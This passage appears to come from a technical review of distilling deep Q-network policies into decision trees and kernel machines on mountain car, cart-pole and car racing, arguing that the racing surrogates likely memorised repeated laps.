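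Measuring similarity is also a problem because the racing machines compare raw pixels. Suppose a straight road runs from top to bottom of a 96-by-96 frame, and road and grass differ by 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Moving the road two pixels sideways changes 384 pixels, for a squared distance of 34.6. Adding a 5-by-5-pixel obstacle that differs from the road by the same 0.3 gives a squared distance of only 2.25. At γ = 0.1, the frame with the shifted road has a similarity of 0.03 to the original, while the frame with the obstacle has a similarity of 0.80, even though a driver would consider the obstacle very important and the shift almost irrelevant.

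Dahlin and colleagues did not ask people whether the frames their kernel rated as similar looked similar. Gevaert, Peck and Saeys (2022) write in *Distilling Deep RL Models Into Interpretable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* that their own similarity-based rules can't reasonably be expected to be interpretable on raw pixels. The claim that kernel machines are interpretable is more plausible when the inputs are a few meaningful quantities, such as position and velocity.

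### When every state resembles only itself

If γ is so large that γ times the squared distance between any two different training states is far above 1, the kernel is 1 for identical training states and practically 0 for different ones. The double sum in the training problem then reduces to the sum of the squared weights. Suppose no state repeats and two actions have equal numbers of training states. By symmetry b is 0, and a state with weight α adds ½α² − α to the quantity being minimised. This is smallest at α = 1, so every training state becomes a support vector with a weight of 1, as long as C is at least 1.

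The resulting machine is a lookup table. Its score is +1 or −1 at a stored state, which gives the right action. At any other state the score is b, which is 0 here and favors neither action.

When the numbers are unequal, the machine chooses the more common action in every new state. Suppose 300 training states are labelled "accelerate" (+1) and 100 "brake" (−1). By Keerthi and Lin's formulas, each braking state gets a weight of 1.5, each accelerating state gets 0.5, and b is 0.5. Every new state then scores 0.5, so the machine accelerates, even if the new state is almost identical to a stored braking state. If C is below 0.75, it accelerates in the stored braking states too. With more than two actions, the most common one wins all its pairings in any new state.

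Repeated states change how many support vectors the machine needs. States repeat, for example, when a controller that always acts the same way drives the same track several times from the same start. Keerthi and Lin assume that no state repeats, but the training problem is easy to extend to repeated states. Copies of a state have a similarity of 1 to each other, so only their total weight A matters. Together, m copies add ½A² − A to the training objective, and A can be at most m × C.

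In the balanced case, the best total weight is again 1. With C = 10, one copy can have all of this weight and the others can have zero. With C = 0.1, four copies can reach a total of only 0.4, so each has the maximum weight of 0.1 and the machine has to store all four. When one action is rarer, a state with that action needs a total weight of up to almost 2, so one copy may be too few at C = 1 but enough at C = 10. If several ways of dividing the weight are equally good, the number of copies stored depends on the details of the solver.

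In this limit, the number of support vectors depends on the repeats in the data and on C, and hardly at all on how complicated the network's policy is. As expected, the share of training frames that the racing machines kept on the three tracks fell from 99% to 70% and then 28% as C rose from 0.1 to 1 and then 10.

The values of γ that Dahlin and colleagues tried, 0.1, 1 and 10 on frames of 9,216 pixels, also suggest that the machine acts as a lookup table. Scikit-learn's default γ is 1 divided by the product of the number of inputs and their variance. For pixels on a scale from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the default is about 0.0027, so the smallest value they tried would be 37 times the default. On a scale from 0 to 255, a difference of ten levels in a single pixel would reduce the similarity between two frames to about 0.00005, even at γ = 0.1. The scikit-learn guide warns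 users to choose the kernel and C carefully when inputs far outnumber examples, as they do here. *Effects of Kernel Function on Nu Support Vector Machines in Extreme Cases* (Ikeda, 2006) analyses a similar limit for a variant of the method and remarks that such extreme kernels are not used in practice.

Cortes and Vapnik cite a result that, if the machine separates the training data without error, its expected error rate on new examples is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples. This ratio was as low as 0.03 in one of their applications, which is a strong guarantee. A ratio of 0.28 gives a weak guarantee, and 0.99 is too high to be useful.

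Steinwart's *Sparseness of Support Vector Machines* shows that, with a Gaussian kernel, the share of training examples that become support vectors approaches twice the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve. This holds as the training set grows without limit, if the penalty on errors increases slowly enough. A DQN always chooses the same action in the same state, so the lowest error rate for its data is zero. Steinwart shows that the share of support vectors then also falls to zero for a version of the machine with b fixed at 0. The proofs assume independent examples, but consecutive frames of a race are not independent. Still, a machine that keeps most of its frames as support vectors has probably seen too little data for its kernel, or has a kernel that is too narrow.

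### Keeping fewer cases

Few studies distil a DQN into a kernel machine, as Dahlin and colleagues noted in 2021. The closest alternatives, some older and some newer, use a different kind of student or teacher, or no teacher. Several need far fewer stored cases.

Relevance vector machines use the same weighted sum of kernels but choose the weights differently. Each weight has its own bell-shaped probability distribution centred on zero, and training adjusts the widths of these distributions to fit the data. Many widths shrink to zero, which fixes their weights at zero and removes the corresponding states from the sum. Lee and Anderson (2016), in the *Proceedings of the 1st International Workshop on Robot Learning and Planning*, used these machines to estimate Q-values in the mountain-car task. One trained controller kept 12 states: 3 for pushing left, 5 for doing nothing and 4 for pushing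 right. In 2 of the 3 states for pushing left, the car is near the bottom of the valley and moving left, so pushing left builds momentum.

Over ten runs, the machines kept an average of 11.5 states, compared with 286 for a controller based on support vectors. (The published maximum of 45 cannot be right, because with a minimum of 8 it would push the average above 11.5.) The two controllers also learned by different algorithms, which may explain part of the difference. Lee and Anderson trained their machines directly on the task, so the result shows that a dozen Gaussian kernels can represent a good mountain-car policy, but not that distilling a DQN would find one.

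Gevaert and colleagues did distil DQNs, into sets of "if–then" rules called neuro-fuzzy controllers. A rule might read "if the velocity is low, then these are the scores of the actions", where "low" is a matter of degree. The degree is a Gaussian function of the input, and a rule with several inputs multiplies their degrees together:

rule strength = exp(−((x₁ − μ₁)/σ₁)²) × exp(−((x₂ − μ₂)/σ₂)²)

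(The formula in the paper's main text lacks the squares, but the procedure for merging rules includes them.) This product is a Gaussian kernel centred on the point (μ₁, μ₂), with a separate width for each input. Each rule therefore works much like a support vector, except that training can move its centre anywhere and adjust its widths. For each action, the controller averages the scores from all the rules, weighted by the rules' strengths, and it chooses the action with the highest average.

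Two rules were enough to match the DQN on the mountain car, and in the example that Gevaert and colleagues print, both use only velocity:

| Rule | Push left | Do nothing | Push right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car moving left | 4.61 | 0.47 | −9.53 |
| Car moving right | −0.42 | −0.50 | 2.62 |

A reader can work out the whole policy from this table. Doing nothing scores below pushing left in both rows, so no mixture of the rules selects it. The controller pushes left when the first rule has more than about 18% of the total strength, and otherwise pushes right. Training matched only the probabilities computed from the scores, and those probabilities depend on the differences between scores. The scores are therefore not Q-values in the usual sense, and one of them is 4.61 even though every return in this task is negative.

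Two rules were also enough to balance a pole. For landing a simulated spacecraft, four rules matched the network in about half the runs, and six did so more consistently. The same controllers failed on all three tasks when Gevaert and colleagues trained them directly by Q-learning, without a network to copy, even with two or three times as many rules. This is better evidence for training a network first than the U-tree comparison, because the student's design stayed the same here.

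Another way to shorten the list is to store one real example, called a prototype, for each action. In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) choose the prototypes automatically. They train a small extra network to group states by action while preserving which states lie near each other. The network learns a centre for each action, and the recorded state nearest that centre becomes the prototype. On the video game Pong, where the teacher was a variant of the DQN, their controller scored 15.0, compared with 12.1 for the teacher and 10.7 with prototypes picked by people. The score depends heavily on the choice of prototypes, since ordinary cluster centres gave −19.5.

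Vamshi and Yang also showed car-racing scenes to two groups of 25 people and asked whether the car would drive safely. One group saw the prototypes and the other got no explanation. Both groups did equally well in familiar scenes, but the group with prototypes was better at anticipating the car's failures in unfamiliar ones. This suggests that stored cases can help people, at least compared with no explanation. However, the method compares states by the numbers in the network's last hidden layer instead of by their pixels. That probably avoids the trouble with shifted roads, but it keeps most of the network in the controller. A viewer can also see the prototype without knowing why the network treats the new scene as similar.

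Kernels can also compress a policy without storing cases. In *Representation of Reinforcement Learning Policies in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, Mazoure, Doan and colleagues (2020) divide states and actions into bins, discard the bins that the policy never visits, and write the remaining table of probabilities as a weighted sum of standard patterns such as waves. They keep only the most important weights and prove limits on how much this can reduce the return. To swing up a pendulum, they needed about a tenth as many parameters as the network. On a version of the mountain car with graded forces, keeping half the weights reduced the standard deviation of returns from 28.1 to 11.0. But the weight of a wave pattern is no easier to interpret than a weight in a network, and their teachers were not DQNs.

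*Hierarchical Support Vector State Partitioning for Distilling Black Box Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Deproost, Asadi and Nowé, 2026) uses support vector machines to divide up the states instead of to choose actions. The method fits one linear formula to all the teacher's actions, then uses the teacher's value estimates to judge where the formula is good enough. A linear support vector machine learns to separate those states from the rest, and the process repeats on the remaining states. A linear machine needs no stored cases because its support vectors combine into one weight per input, as in a slanted cut of a decision tree.

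On a spacecraft-landing task with graded thrust, this method needed 10 formulas, 82.1% fewer than the average of 55.9 for the group's earlier Voronoi method, which sends each state to the formula with the nearest stored centre. The count was exactly 10 in all 20 experiments, probably because the user sets the maximum depth in advance. The average return was 166.3, slightly above the teacher's 161.8, but its spread was almost four times as large (31.1 against 8.3). The teacher was again not a DQN. To decide whether a formula is good enough, the method divides the estimated value of the formula's action by the value of the state and accepts high ratios. This test can accept poor actions when values are negative. For example, an action worth −12 in a state worth −10 gets a ratio of 1.2 and passes.

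## How closely do small trees match the network on simple control tasks?

Dahlin and colleagues tested hard and soft trees on mountain car and cart-pole, a pole-balancing task. On both tasks, some small trees earned as much reward as the network they were trained to copy. It is harder to judge how closely their behavior matched the network's, because the answer depends on the measure used and the states tested.

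### Return, agreement and value error

Dahlin and colleagues ran 100 test episodes for each controller. The average return depends partly on the starting states that the simulator happens to draw, so they report it with a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly

average ± 1.96 × s ÷ √n

where s is the standard deviation of the returns and n is the number of episodes. With a standard deviation of 20, for example, 100 episodes give an interval of ±3.9. The formula is misleading when every episode ends the same way. A controller that balances the pole for the full time in all 100 episodes has a standard deviation of zero, so the interval has no width. Yet a controller that fails 3% of the time would still get through 100 episodes without a failure about one time in 20.

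Policy accuracy is the share of tested states in which the tree and network choose the same action, regardless of reward. For each control task, Dahlin and colleagues tested an even grid of 10,000 states, which was practical because each state needs only one decision from each controller. Other researchers use held-out data, which are states from the teacher's own episodes that the student did not train on. For example, *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) tests its trees on 20,000 held-out states. A grid gives every region of the state space equal weight, while held-out data give most weight to the states that the teacher visits most.

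Dahlin and colleagues also introduced a measure based on empirical value functions. An empirical value function lists the return that a controller actually collected from each of a set of starting states. It takes a whole episode per starting state, but it works for trees that name actions without estimating their value. With m starting states, the error is

RMSE = √( (1/m) × Σ (V_network(s) − V_tree(s))² )

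NRMSE = RMSE ÷ max |V_tree(s)|

RMSE is the root-mean-square error, and the N stands for "normalised". Here are invented returns for a network and two trees on the mountain car:

| Starting state | Network | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −110 | −110 | −85 |
| 2 | −120 | −120 | −95 |
| 3 | −140 | −140 | −115 |
| 4 | −150 | −200 | −125 |

Tree A gets the same return as the network from three of the starts and never reaches the hilltop from the fourth. Its squared differences are 0, 0, 0 and 2,500, which average 625, so the RMSE is 25. Its largest absolute return is 200, so the normalised error is 25 ÷ 200 = 0.125. Tree B reaches the hilltop 25 steps sooner than the network from every start. Its RMSE is also 25, but its largest absolute return is 125, so its normalised error is 0.20.

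Tree B looks less faithful than tree A only because the formula divides by the tree's own largest return. Dividing by the network's largest return, 150, would give both trees an error of 0.167. On cart-pole, where rewards are positive, the formula has the opposite effect and exaggerates the errors of bad trees. If the network balances the pole for 200 steps from every start, a tree that balances it for 150 steps has an error of 50 ÷ 150 = 0.33. A tree that balances it for 50 steps falls three times as far short, but its error is 150 ÷ 50 = 3, which is nine times as large.

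Grids have a different weakness in that they include states no controller ever reaches. According to *Mountain Car* in the documentation for Gymnasium, the library that now maintains the task, positions run from −1.2 to 0.6, but the episode ends at 0.5. If the grid's 100 positions are spread evenly over the full range, six lie beyond the finish, so 600 of the 10,000 test states are meaningless.

Some states before the finish are also impossible. Each step changes the car's velocity by

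push − 0.0025 × cos(3 × position)

where the push is −0.001, 0 or 0.001. Every run starts in the valley, so a car moving left at position 0.4 must have climbed past that point and turned round before 0.5. Over such a short distance, gravity and the engine together can bring it to a speed of only about 0.018, while the grid tests leftward speeds of up to 0.07. The network never trained on such states, and its choices there are accidents of extrapolation. A tree loses policy accuracy whenever it fails to reproduce them.

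### How the measures relate to the criteria of 1995

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle set out their criteria for extracted rules in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995). They had classifiers in mind, where each example has a known correct answer. The four criteria correspond to the tree experiments as follows:

| Criterion | Meaning for extracted rules | Counterpart for the trees |
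|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of new examples classified correctly | Average return |
| Fidelity | Share of examples on which rules and network agree | Policy accuracy and value error |
| Consistency | Whether different training sessions give the same result | None |
| Comprehensibility | Number of rules and of conditions per rule | Number of parameters |

Despite its name, policy accuracy is a form of fidelity. Accuracy in the original sense does not apply to a control task, because nobody has labelled each state with the correct push, so average return has to take its place. (A review of 89 papers by El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, lists a further criterion, completeness, which is the share of inputs that the rules cover. A decision tree gives an action for every state, so it is always complete.)

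Researchers have used both a strict and a lenient definition of consistency. Dancey, Bandar and McLean (2007), in *Logistic Model Tree Extraction From Artificial Neural Networks*, use the strict one, which requires separate training sessions of the network to lead to the same set of rules. Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, measure only the share of test examples on which the trees from all sessions give the same answer. Two trees can have different structures, as the repeated imitations by Ding and colleagues did, and still be consistent by the lenient definition. Dahlin and colleagues measured neither kind of consistency, so it is hard to tell whether a difference between two of their trees would appear again after a second training run.

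Where the network is wrong, rules extracted from it cannot both match its output (fidelity) and be correct (accuracy). Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, therefore recommends ignoring fidelity if the rules will replace the network and ignoring accuracy if they will explain it.

Fidelity and performance can conflict in practice on the mountain car, because the network that Dahlin and colleagues copied was slow. It averaged 154 steps to the hilltop, while the network of Liu and colleagues averaged 126 and the DQN distilled in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) needed 101. A tree that reached the hilltop 50 steps sooner than the network it copied would match that network less closely, even though it controlled the car better.

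### Mountain car

The network's average return was −154.05 ± 0.79. The hard and soft trees had depths of 2 to 9 and learned from the balanced table of the network's decisions.

The hard trees improved with depth and matched the network's return from depth 7 onwards, while the soft trees performed best at depth 5. The difference may come from how the trees are built. CART turns a tree of depth 6 into one of depth 7 by adding splits, so the deeper tree is at least as accurate on the training data. A soft tree is trained from scratch at each depth, with about twice as many nodes for every extra level, and gradient descent may converge to a worse solution. The peak at depth 5 could also be due to chance, since the training runs were not repeated.

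A policy accuracy of about 80% was enough for a return comparable to the network's. The soft tree that reached this level had fewer parameters and a smaller value error than the hard trees that did.

On a grid of 10,000 states, 80% accuracy means that the tree and the network disagree in 2,000. Some of these states are probably never reached in any run. In others, the actions probably have nearly equal values, as in the earlier example where the best and worst pushes differed by less than one point of return. A tree that chooses the second-best action in such a state loses at most one step, and may recover it later.

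Dhebar, Deb and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees*, found something similar with a different kind of tree. They recorded 10,000 steps from 92 successful mountain-car runs, about 109 steps per run, and fitted a tree with two tests. Each test is a formula with powers of position and velocity, so its boundary can be curved. The tree disagreed with the teacher in about 8.1% of states but reached the hilltop in 99.8% of episodes. In part of the position–velocity chart, the teacher's three actions were so mixed that an exact copy would have needed very complicated boundaries, which were evidently unnecessary for reaching the hilltop. But reaching the hilltop within 200 steps is an easier standard than matching the teacher's return, and a tree could meet it while taking many more steps than the teacher.

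The value error hardly changed with depth, even as the hard trees' returns improved. One reason may be that the returns lie in a narrow band. From a start where the network needs 154 steps, a tree that never reaches the hilltop scores only 46 points worse, because the episode stops at 200. Its normalised error is 46 ÷ 200 = 0.23. If Dahlin and colleagues discounted the returns at 0.99 per step, as their definition of a value implies, the two returns would be −78.7 and −86.6, and the error would shrink to 0.09. The starting states are also spread across the state space, and in some the car is so close to the hilltop, or moving so fast, that almost any tree gets there in about the same time as the network.

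Dahlin and colleagues conclude that policy accuracy predicted return better than value error did. They limit this conclusion to their choice of trees, training method and task, which is justified given that they had only sixteen trees.

Newer trees also match their teachers on these tasks. Ringer and Tokic's mountain-car tree averaged −102 against its teacher's −101, and their pole-balancing tree scored 488 against 500. The tree in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* kept its pole up for 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes.

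### Cart-pole

In cart-pole, a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. According to Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, each step earns one point, and the episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. Dahlin and colleagues used a version that also stops after 200 steps, so the highest possible return is 200. All four state values start between −0.05 and 0.05. The angle is in radians, so the pole starts within about 3 degrees of vertical.

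The network scored 200 in all 100 test episodes. Dahlin and colleagues recorded 750 episodes, which should give 150,000 states. Balancing the left and right pushes left 148,452 states, a small reduction because the network pushed in each direction almost equally often.

Every hard tree except the one of depth 3 scored the maximum of 200, including the tree of depth 2, which has at most three tests. The soft trees of depths 2 to 5 and 7 also matched the network within their confidence intervals, but those of depths 6, 8 and 9 did not.

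The failure at depth 3 is odd. If this tree was trained on the same data as the depth-2 tree, it matches the recorded decisions at least as well, yet it controls the pole worse. The extra splits must have changed the action in some states that matter for balancing the pole. Dahlin and colleagues don't explain the failure, and repeating the experiment with fresh data would show whether it recurs.

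The data and the training target matter more here than the type of tree. Liu and colleagues also used CART on cart-pole, but they trained their trees to predict Q-values, partly from the network's poor early play. Those trees averaged only 100.5, compared with 175.5 for the network. Dahlin and colleagues trained their trees to predict only actions, using only episodes from a fully trained network that never dropped the pole.

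The fidelity measures had little to do with the returns. Policy accuracy was almost the same for hard trees of every depth, including the one that failed. Among soft trees it was highest at depth 9, where the return fell short of the network's. The value error generally fell as the trees grew deeper, up to depth 8, although a hard tree of depth 2 already had a perfect return. (The paper also states that soft trees more accurate than the hard ones matched the network, apart from depth 6. This cannot be right if the tree of depth 9 was the most accurate soft tree and did not match.)

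Dahlin and colleagues suggest that the narrow starting range is responsible, because the grids cover many states that a good controller seldom reaches. The grid used to compute the value error supports this explanation. They started episodes from 5 values of each input, or 625 combinations. (The caption of the plot gives 20 values, which would mean 160,000 episodes for each controller.) The cart's position ranged over ±2.4 and the pole's angle over ±12 degrees, while both velocities stayed within ±0.05. If the values are evenly spaced and include both ends of each range, only the 25 combinations with position and angle both at zero could occur as the start of a normal episode.

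In many of the others, the controller cannot affect the return. A version of the cart-pole simulator that Google (2020) published moves the cart and pole by their old velocities before the new push takes effect. The episode therefore ends after one step if the pole starts at 12 degrees and is already tipping outwards, or if the cart starts at the edge and is moving outwards. This applies to 184 of the 625 combinations. The network and every tree collect the same return from them, so they lower the error however poorly a tree matches the network.

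The grid for policy accuracy includes positions and angles that a good controller avoids, but leaves out the velocities at which the controller makes many of its decisions. According to the simulator's equations, one push on an upright, motionless pole changes the cart's velocity by 0.195 units per second and the pole's angular velocity by 0.29 radians per second. The first push therefore takes every normal episode outside the grid's velocity limit of 0.05, and the cart and pole return to the tested range only when later pushes happen to cancel out.

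### Why agreement predicted return on one task and not the other

Policy accuracy tracked return on the mountain car, but neither fidelity measure did on cart-pole. Among the hard trees on cart-pole, accuracy and return each varied little with depth, although the depth-3 tree had a lower return with similar accuracy. Dahlin and colleagues see the clearest correspondence on cart-pole in these trees, but accuracy and return varied too little to show that one predicts the other.

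The starting range alone cannot explain why the tasks differ, because mountain-car episodes also start in a small region, with the car at rest between −0.6 and −0.4. But the car has to swing up both slopes to gain speed, so a successful run passes through a large part of the grid, and accuracy on the grid is some indication of the tree's accuracy during a run. A successful cart-pole run stays near the centre with the pole nearly upright, where the grid has few points.

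The return also distinguishes controllers more finely on the mountain car than on cart-pole. Each wasted step on the mountain car lowers the return by one point, so a slightly worse copy gets a slightly lower return. On cart-pole, a tree that barely keeps the pole up for 200 steps scores the same as one that could balance it indefinitely. The later 500-step version of the task would separate these two trees better.

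Liu and colleagues describe the problem as a balance between coverage, which means matching the network across a large part of the state space, and optimality, which means matching it in the states that matter most for performance. A perfect copy would achieve both and earn exactly the network's return. An approximate copy makes errors, and an average over a grid does not show whether they fall in states the controller will meet. Dahlin and colleagues therefore plan to measure closed-loop behaviour in future work, meaning how a controller behaves when its own actions determine the next state.

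## What did the car-racing experiment show about trees and kernel machines?

In car racing, the third task Dahlin and colleagues tried, the state is an image of 9,216 pixels, compared with two numbers for the mountain car and four for the cart-pole. Hard trees and kernel machines both matched the network, but the published figures suggest that both may only have repeated a lap from their training data.

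### Three tracks and twelve actions

The simulator shows a car and its track from above. According to Gymnasium's *Car Racing*, the controller loses 0.1 points per frame and earns 1,000/N points for each new track tile the car visits, where N is the number of tiles. A car that visits every tile in 732 frames therefore scores 1,000 − 73.2 = 926.8. Each episode normally has a new random track, and the target score is 900.

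Dahlin and colleagues made the task easier. They used three fixed tracks (an ellipse, a square and a zigzag) and always started the car at rest from the same point. They also converted the 96-by-96 colour image to grey and limited the controls. The car can steer left, right or straight, accelerate or not, and brake or not, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 actions.

They trained one DQN for each track and a fourth on all three tracks in rotation. Each network had two convolutional layers, which detect small patterns anywhere in the image, followed by two ordinary layers. All four completed their tracks with at least 850 points. DQNs score much lower on random tracks. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) lists an average score of 343 for one, and *Deep Active Inference for Pixel-Based Discrete Control* (2021) reports 515 for another. The networks also differ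 in other ways, but a fixed track is clearly easier because the controller only has to learn one sequence of bends.

The training data for the surrogates came from a few laps by each network:

| Tracks | Episodes | Samples | Samples ÷ episodes per track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipse | 10 | 2,310 | 231 |
| Square | 10 | 2,500 | 250 |
| Zigzag | 10 | 3,320 | 332 |
| All three | 4 on each track | 4,068 | 1,017 |

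Each sample is a frame paired with the action the network chose. The last row combines three laps, one on each track. The network that learned all three tracks needed 1,017 samples for the three laps, while the three specialist networks needed 813 in total (231 + 250 + 332).

Dahlin and colleagues trained on a random 90% of the samples and measured policy accuracy on the other 10%, the validation frames. An even grid of test states, like the one used for the mountain car, would be impossible with 9,216 inputs, and nearly all of its images would be noise.

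### Which surrogates could drive

Hard trees needed to be much deeper for car racing than for the simpler tasks. On each single track, trees of depth 16 or more had nearly perfect accuracy and matched the network's return. On the three tracks together, accuracy rose steadily with depth and passed 99% by depth 20. This was the largest depth tested and the only one that matched the network.

Kernel machines seemed easier to tune. Dahlin and colleagues tried nine combinations of the kernel parameter γ and the penalty C, setting each to 0.1, 1 or 10. Every machine with C at 1 or 10 reached perfect validation accuracy and matched the network's return, regardless of γ. The machines with C at 0.1 failed, and Dahlin and colleagues note that an accuracy of up to about 60% still gave an essentially unusable driver.

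Soft trees never completed the task, and the paper doesn't explain why. Training may have failed to find the right weights, as it may have done with the deepest soft trees on the mountain car. Lack of capacity probably wasn't the cause. A slanted cut through 9,216 dimensions can usually separate a few thousand distinct points into any two groups, so even a small soft tree could probably represent the recorded decisions.

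Kernel machines looked like the best surrogates for a network that works from images, but in this experiment they probably worked as lookup tables because their γ values were so large. They had perfect accuracy, and those with the fewest support vectors were among the best drivers. They also hardly needed tuning, whereas a Gaussian kernel machine is normally very sensitive to γ, according to scikit-learn's *RBF SVM parameters*. A lookup table can be perfect on validation frames only if those frames are also in the training set.

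### Was every lap the same?

The validation frames would be copies of training frames if the network drove the same lap in every episode. Dahlin and colleagues do not say whether it did, but their set-up makes identical laps likely. The car always started at rest from the same point on a fixed track, and a DQN that takes its highest-scoring action always chooses the same action for the same image. The simulator's physics engine, Box2D, uses no random numbers. According to its documentation, the same input on the same build reproduces a simulation exactly. The laps would differ only if the researchers added random actions while recording, or if something else in the simulator varied between episodes.

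The sample counts fit this explanation, though they are weak evidence on their own. Ten identical laps must give a multiple of ten samples, and all three single-track totals are multiples of ten. Four identical laps on each of three tracks must give a multiple of four, as 4,068 is. But rounding would also produce totals that end in zero, and a quarter of all whole numbers are multiples of four.

The perfect accuracy at γ = 10 is stronger evidence that the validation frames were copies of training frames. In the earlier example of a straight road, a sideways shift of two pixels gave a squared distance of 34.6. A shift of one pixel gives half that, 17.3, so at γ = 10 the similarity of the two frames is about 10⁻⁷⁵. If the validation frames were new images, even ones shifted by only one pixel from the training images, the machine would choose the most common action in nearly all of them. Exact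 copies have a similarity of 1 for every γ, which would explain why γ made no difference.

The number of support vectors points the same way. The training set for the three tracks had about 3,661 frames, 90% of 4,068. If each lap was repeated four times, only about 1,017 of these frames were distinct, and 1,017 ÷ 3,661 is 27.8%. Dahlin and colleagues report that the machine with C = 10 kept 28% of its training points, which would be almost exactly one copy of each frame:

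| C | Share of training points kept | Approximate number | Copies per distinct frame, if laps repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 3,624 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 70% | 2,563 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 28% | 1,025 | 1.0 |

A lower C generally leads to more support vectors, as scikit-learn notes, so a falling share would not be surprising by itself. But Keerthi and Lin's formulas imply that a machine with a kernel this narrow would have used nearly 100% of the points as support vectors in all three rows if no frame repeated.

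The middle row fits less well. At C = 1, two copies of a frame can carry all the weight it needs in a comparison between two actions, so the machine could have used two copies instead of 2.5. Comparisons for different pairs of actions may have used different copies, which would raise the total, but the published figures don't show whether they did.

### Why C = 0.1 would fail

Repeated laps would also explain why the controllers trained with the low penalty drove so poorly. On the three tracks, each distinct frame has at most four copies in the training set, and at C = 0.1 these can move the score by no more than 0.4. When one action is more common than the other, the constant b shifts the score towards it by at least 0.6. The kernel machine therefore picks the more common action even in stored frames where the network chose the rarer one, and the car does the same thing in every frame. A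 car that always accelerates straight ahead, for example, would leave the road at the first bend. An accuracy of 60% would mean only that the network chose the more common action 60% of the time.

On a single track, each frame has about nine copies in the training set, which together can move the score by 0.9 when C = 0.1. A machine with that setting would correctly classify the stored frames of a rarer action unless the other action was more than about nine times as common. If such machines failed equally badly on single tracks, either one action was far more common than the other or the explanation is incomplete.

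The same reasoning explains why the machines with a higher C drove perfectly. The first frame of a test lap is in the training data, so the machine chooses the network's action. This produces the second recorded frame, and the process repeats until the end of the lap. The machine gets the same return as the network without processing a new image. One wrong action can take the car to a frame that isn't in the training data, where the machine falls back on the most common action, so a moderately accurate machine may drive little better than a useless one.

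The trees may have relied on repetition too. If the laps were identical, the ellipse has 231 distinct frames, and a balanced tree of depth 8 has 256 leaves, so each frame could have its own leaf. Depth 10 would be enough for all 1,017 frames of the three tracks. CART does not grow balanced trees, so it may need more levels, but depths of 16 and 20 leave plenty of room to memorise every frame. Unlike the kernel machine, though, a tree does not depend on exact copies. If road ahead and to the left makes a certain pixel dark, a test on that pixel can give the right answer in a frame that was not in the training data. The deepest tree on the three tracks may have generalised in this way to some extent. An accuracy just above 99% would leave up to three wrong actions in an average lap of 339 frames, and the tree still matched the network.

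### Tests that would settle it

Anyone with the recorded frames could check for repeated laps by counting the distinct images. Splitting the data by episode, the usual remedy when neighbouring frames are very similar, would not help if every episode is the same lap, because the held-out episodes would be copies of the training data. Holding out one of the three tracks would avoid this problem.

To find out whether a surrogate can drive, researchers would have to test it in situations that were not in its training data, such as new starting points, new tracks or small disturbances during the lap. They should run the same tests on the network, because a network trained on three tracks may also fail on a fourth.

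*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) demonstrates how much a small disturbance can reveal. The paper tests a program called the Brute, which exploits the fact that Atari games always respond to the same actions in the same way. The Brute builds up a record of the action sequences it has tried and follows the best one so far. The researchers then introduced "sticky actions", which means that at each step the game has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. These are the average scores in two of the five games tested:

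| Game | Brute, normal | Brute, sticky | DQN, normal | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute appears to be about twice as good as the DQN in both games without the disturbance, but its scores fall by 90% or more when the disturbance is added, while the DQN's barely change. A kernel machine that had memorised a lap should fail similarly, and a tree that had learned to respond to the road should cope better. Random starts alone would not have revealed the Brute's weakness, because the game remains predictable after the start and the program can learn a new sequence for each one. Random starts would be a harder test for the racing surrogates, which were no longer learning and had been trained from only one start per track.

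### What a test on one pixel means

Even a tree that could drive on new tracks would be hard to read, although a person might understand an individual test. Suppose the first test is whether the pixel in row 40, column 52 is brighter than 0.45. The camera follows the car, so this pixel always covers the same place relative to the car, perhaps a little ahead and to the left. If the grass is lighter than the road, the test distinguishes grass from road at that spot, which may seem a sensible thing to check.

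On a fixed track, though, the same test might only identify a place on the lap. CART can choose from 9,216 pixels, and in a training set with a few hundred distinct frames, many pixels probably separate the actions about equally well. The chosen pixel may simply have been bright in the 20 frames before a certain bend, in which case the test would be no use on another track. A reader cannot distinguish the two cases by looking at the threshold.

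A tree could also use the strip at the bottom of the image, which displays the car's speed, the position of the steering wheel and other readings. A test on a pixel in the speed bar is easy to interpret, because the pixel lights up above a certain speed. A pixel in the steering display shows how the car is already steering. If the network often keeps steering the same way for several frames, a tree could predict many of its actions from that pixel without using the road. *Deep Active Inference for Pixel-Based Discrete Control* describes removing the strip before training, while Dahlin and colleagues describe using the full frame.

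One decision in a tree of depth 16 can involve 16 of these tests. Vamshi and Yang write that tree surrogates do not scale to images. The racing trees are a weak counterexample if they drove only laps from their training data. Either way, their tests would be hard to interpret.

### Objects instead of pixels

Much of the difficulty comes from the image rather than the driving. *MicroRacer* (2022), which presents a simpler racing simulator for teaching, criticises the pixel version for shifting the problem from learning to drive to processing the picture, which it calls a "pointless and onerous burden". Ha and Schmidhuber point out that a small network can easily learn to drive from hand-made inputs such as angles, positions and velocities.

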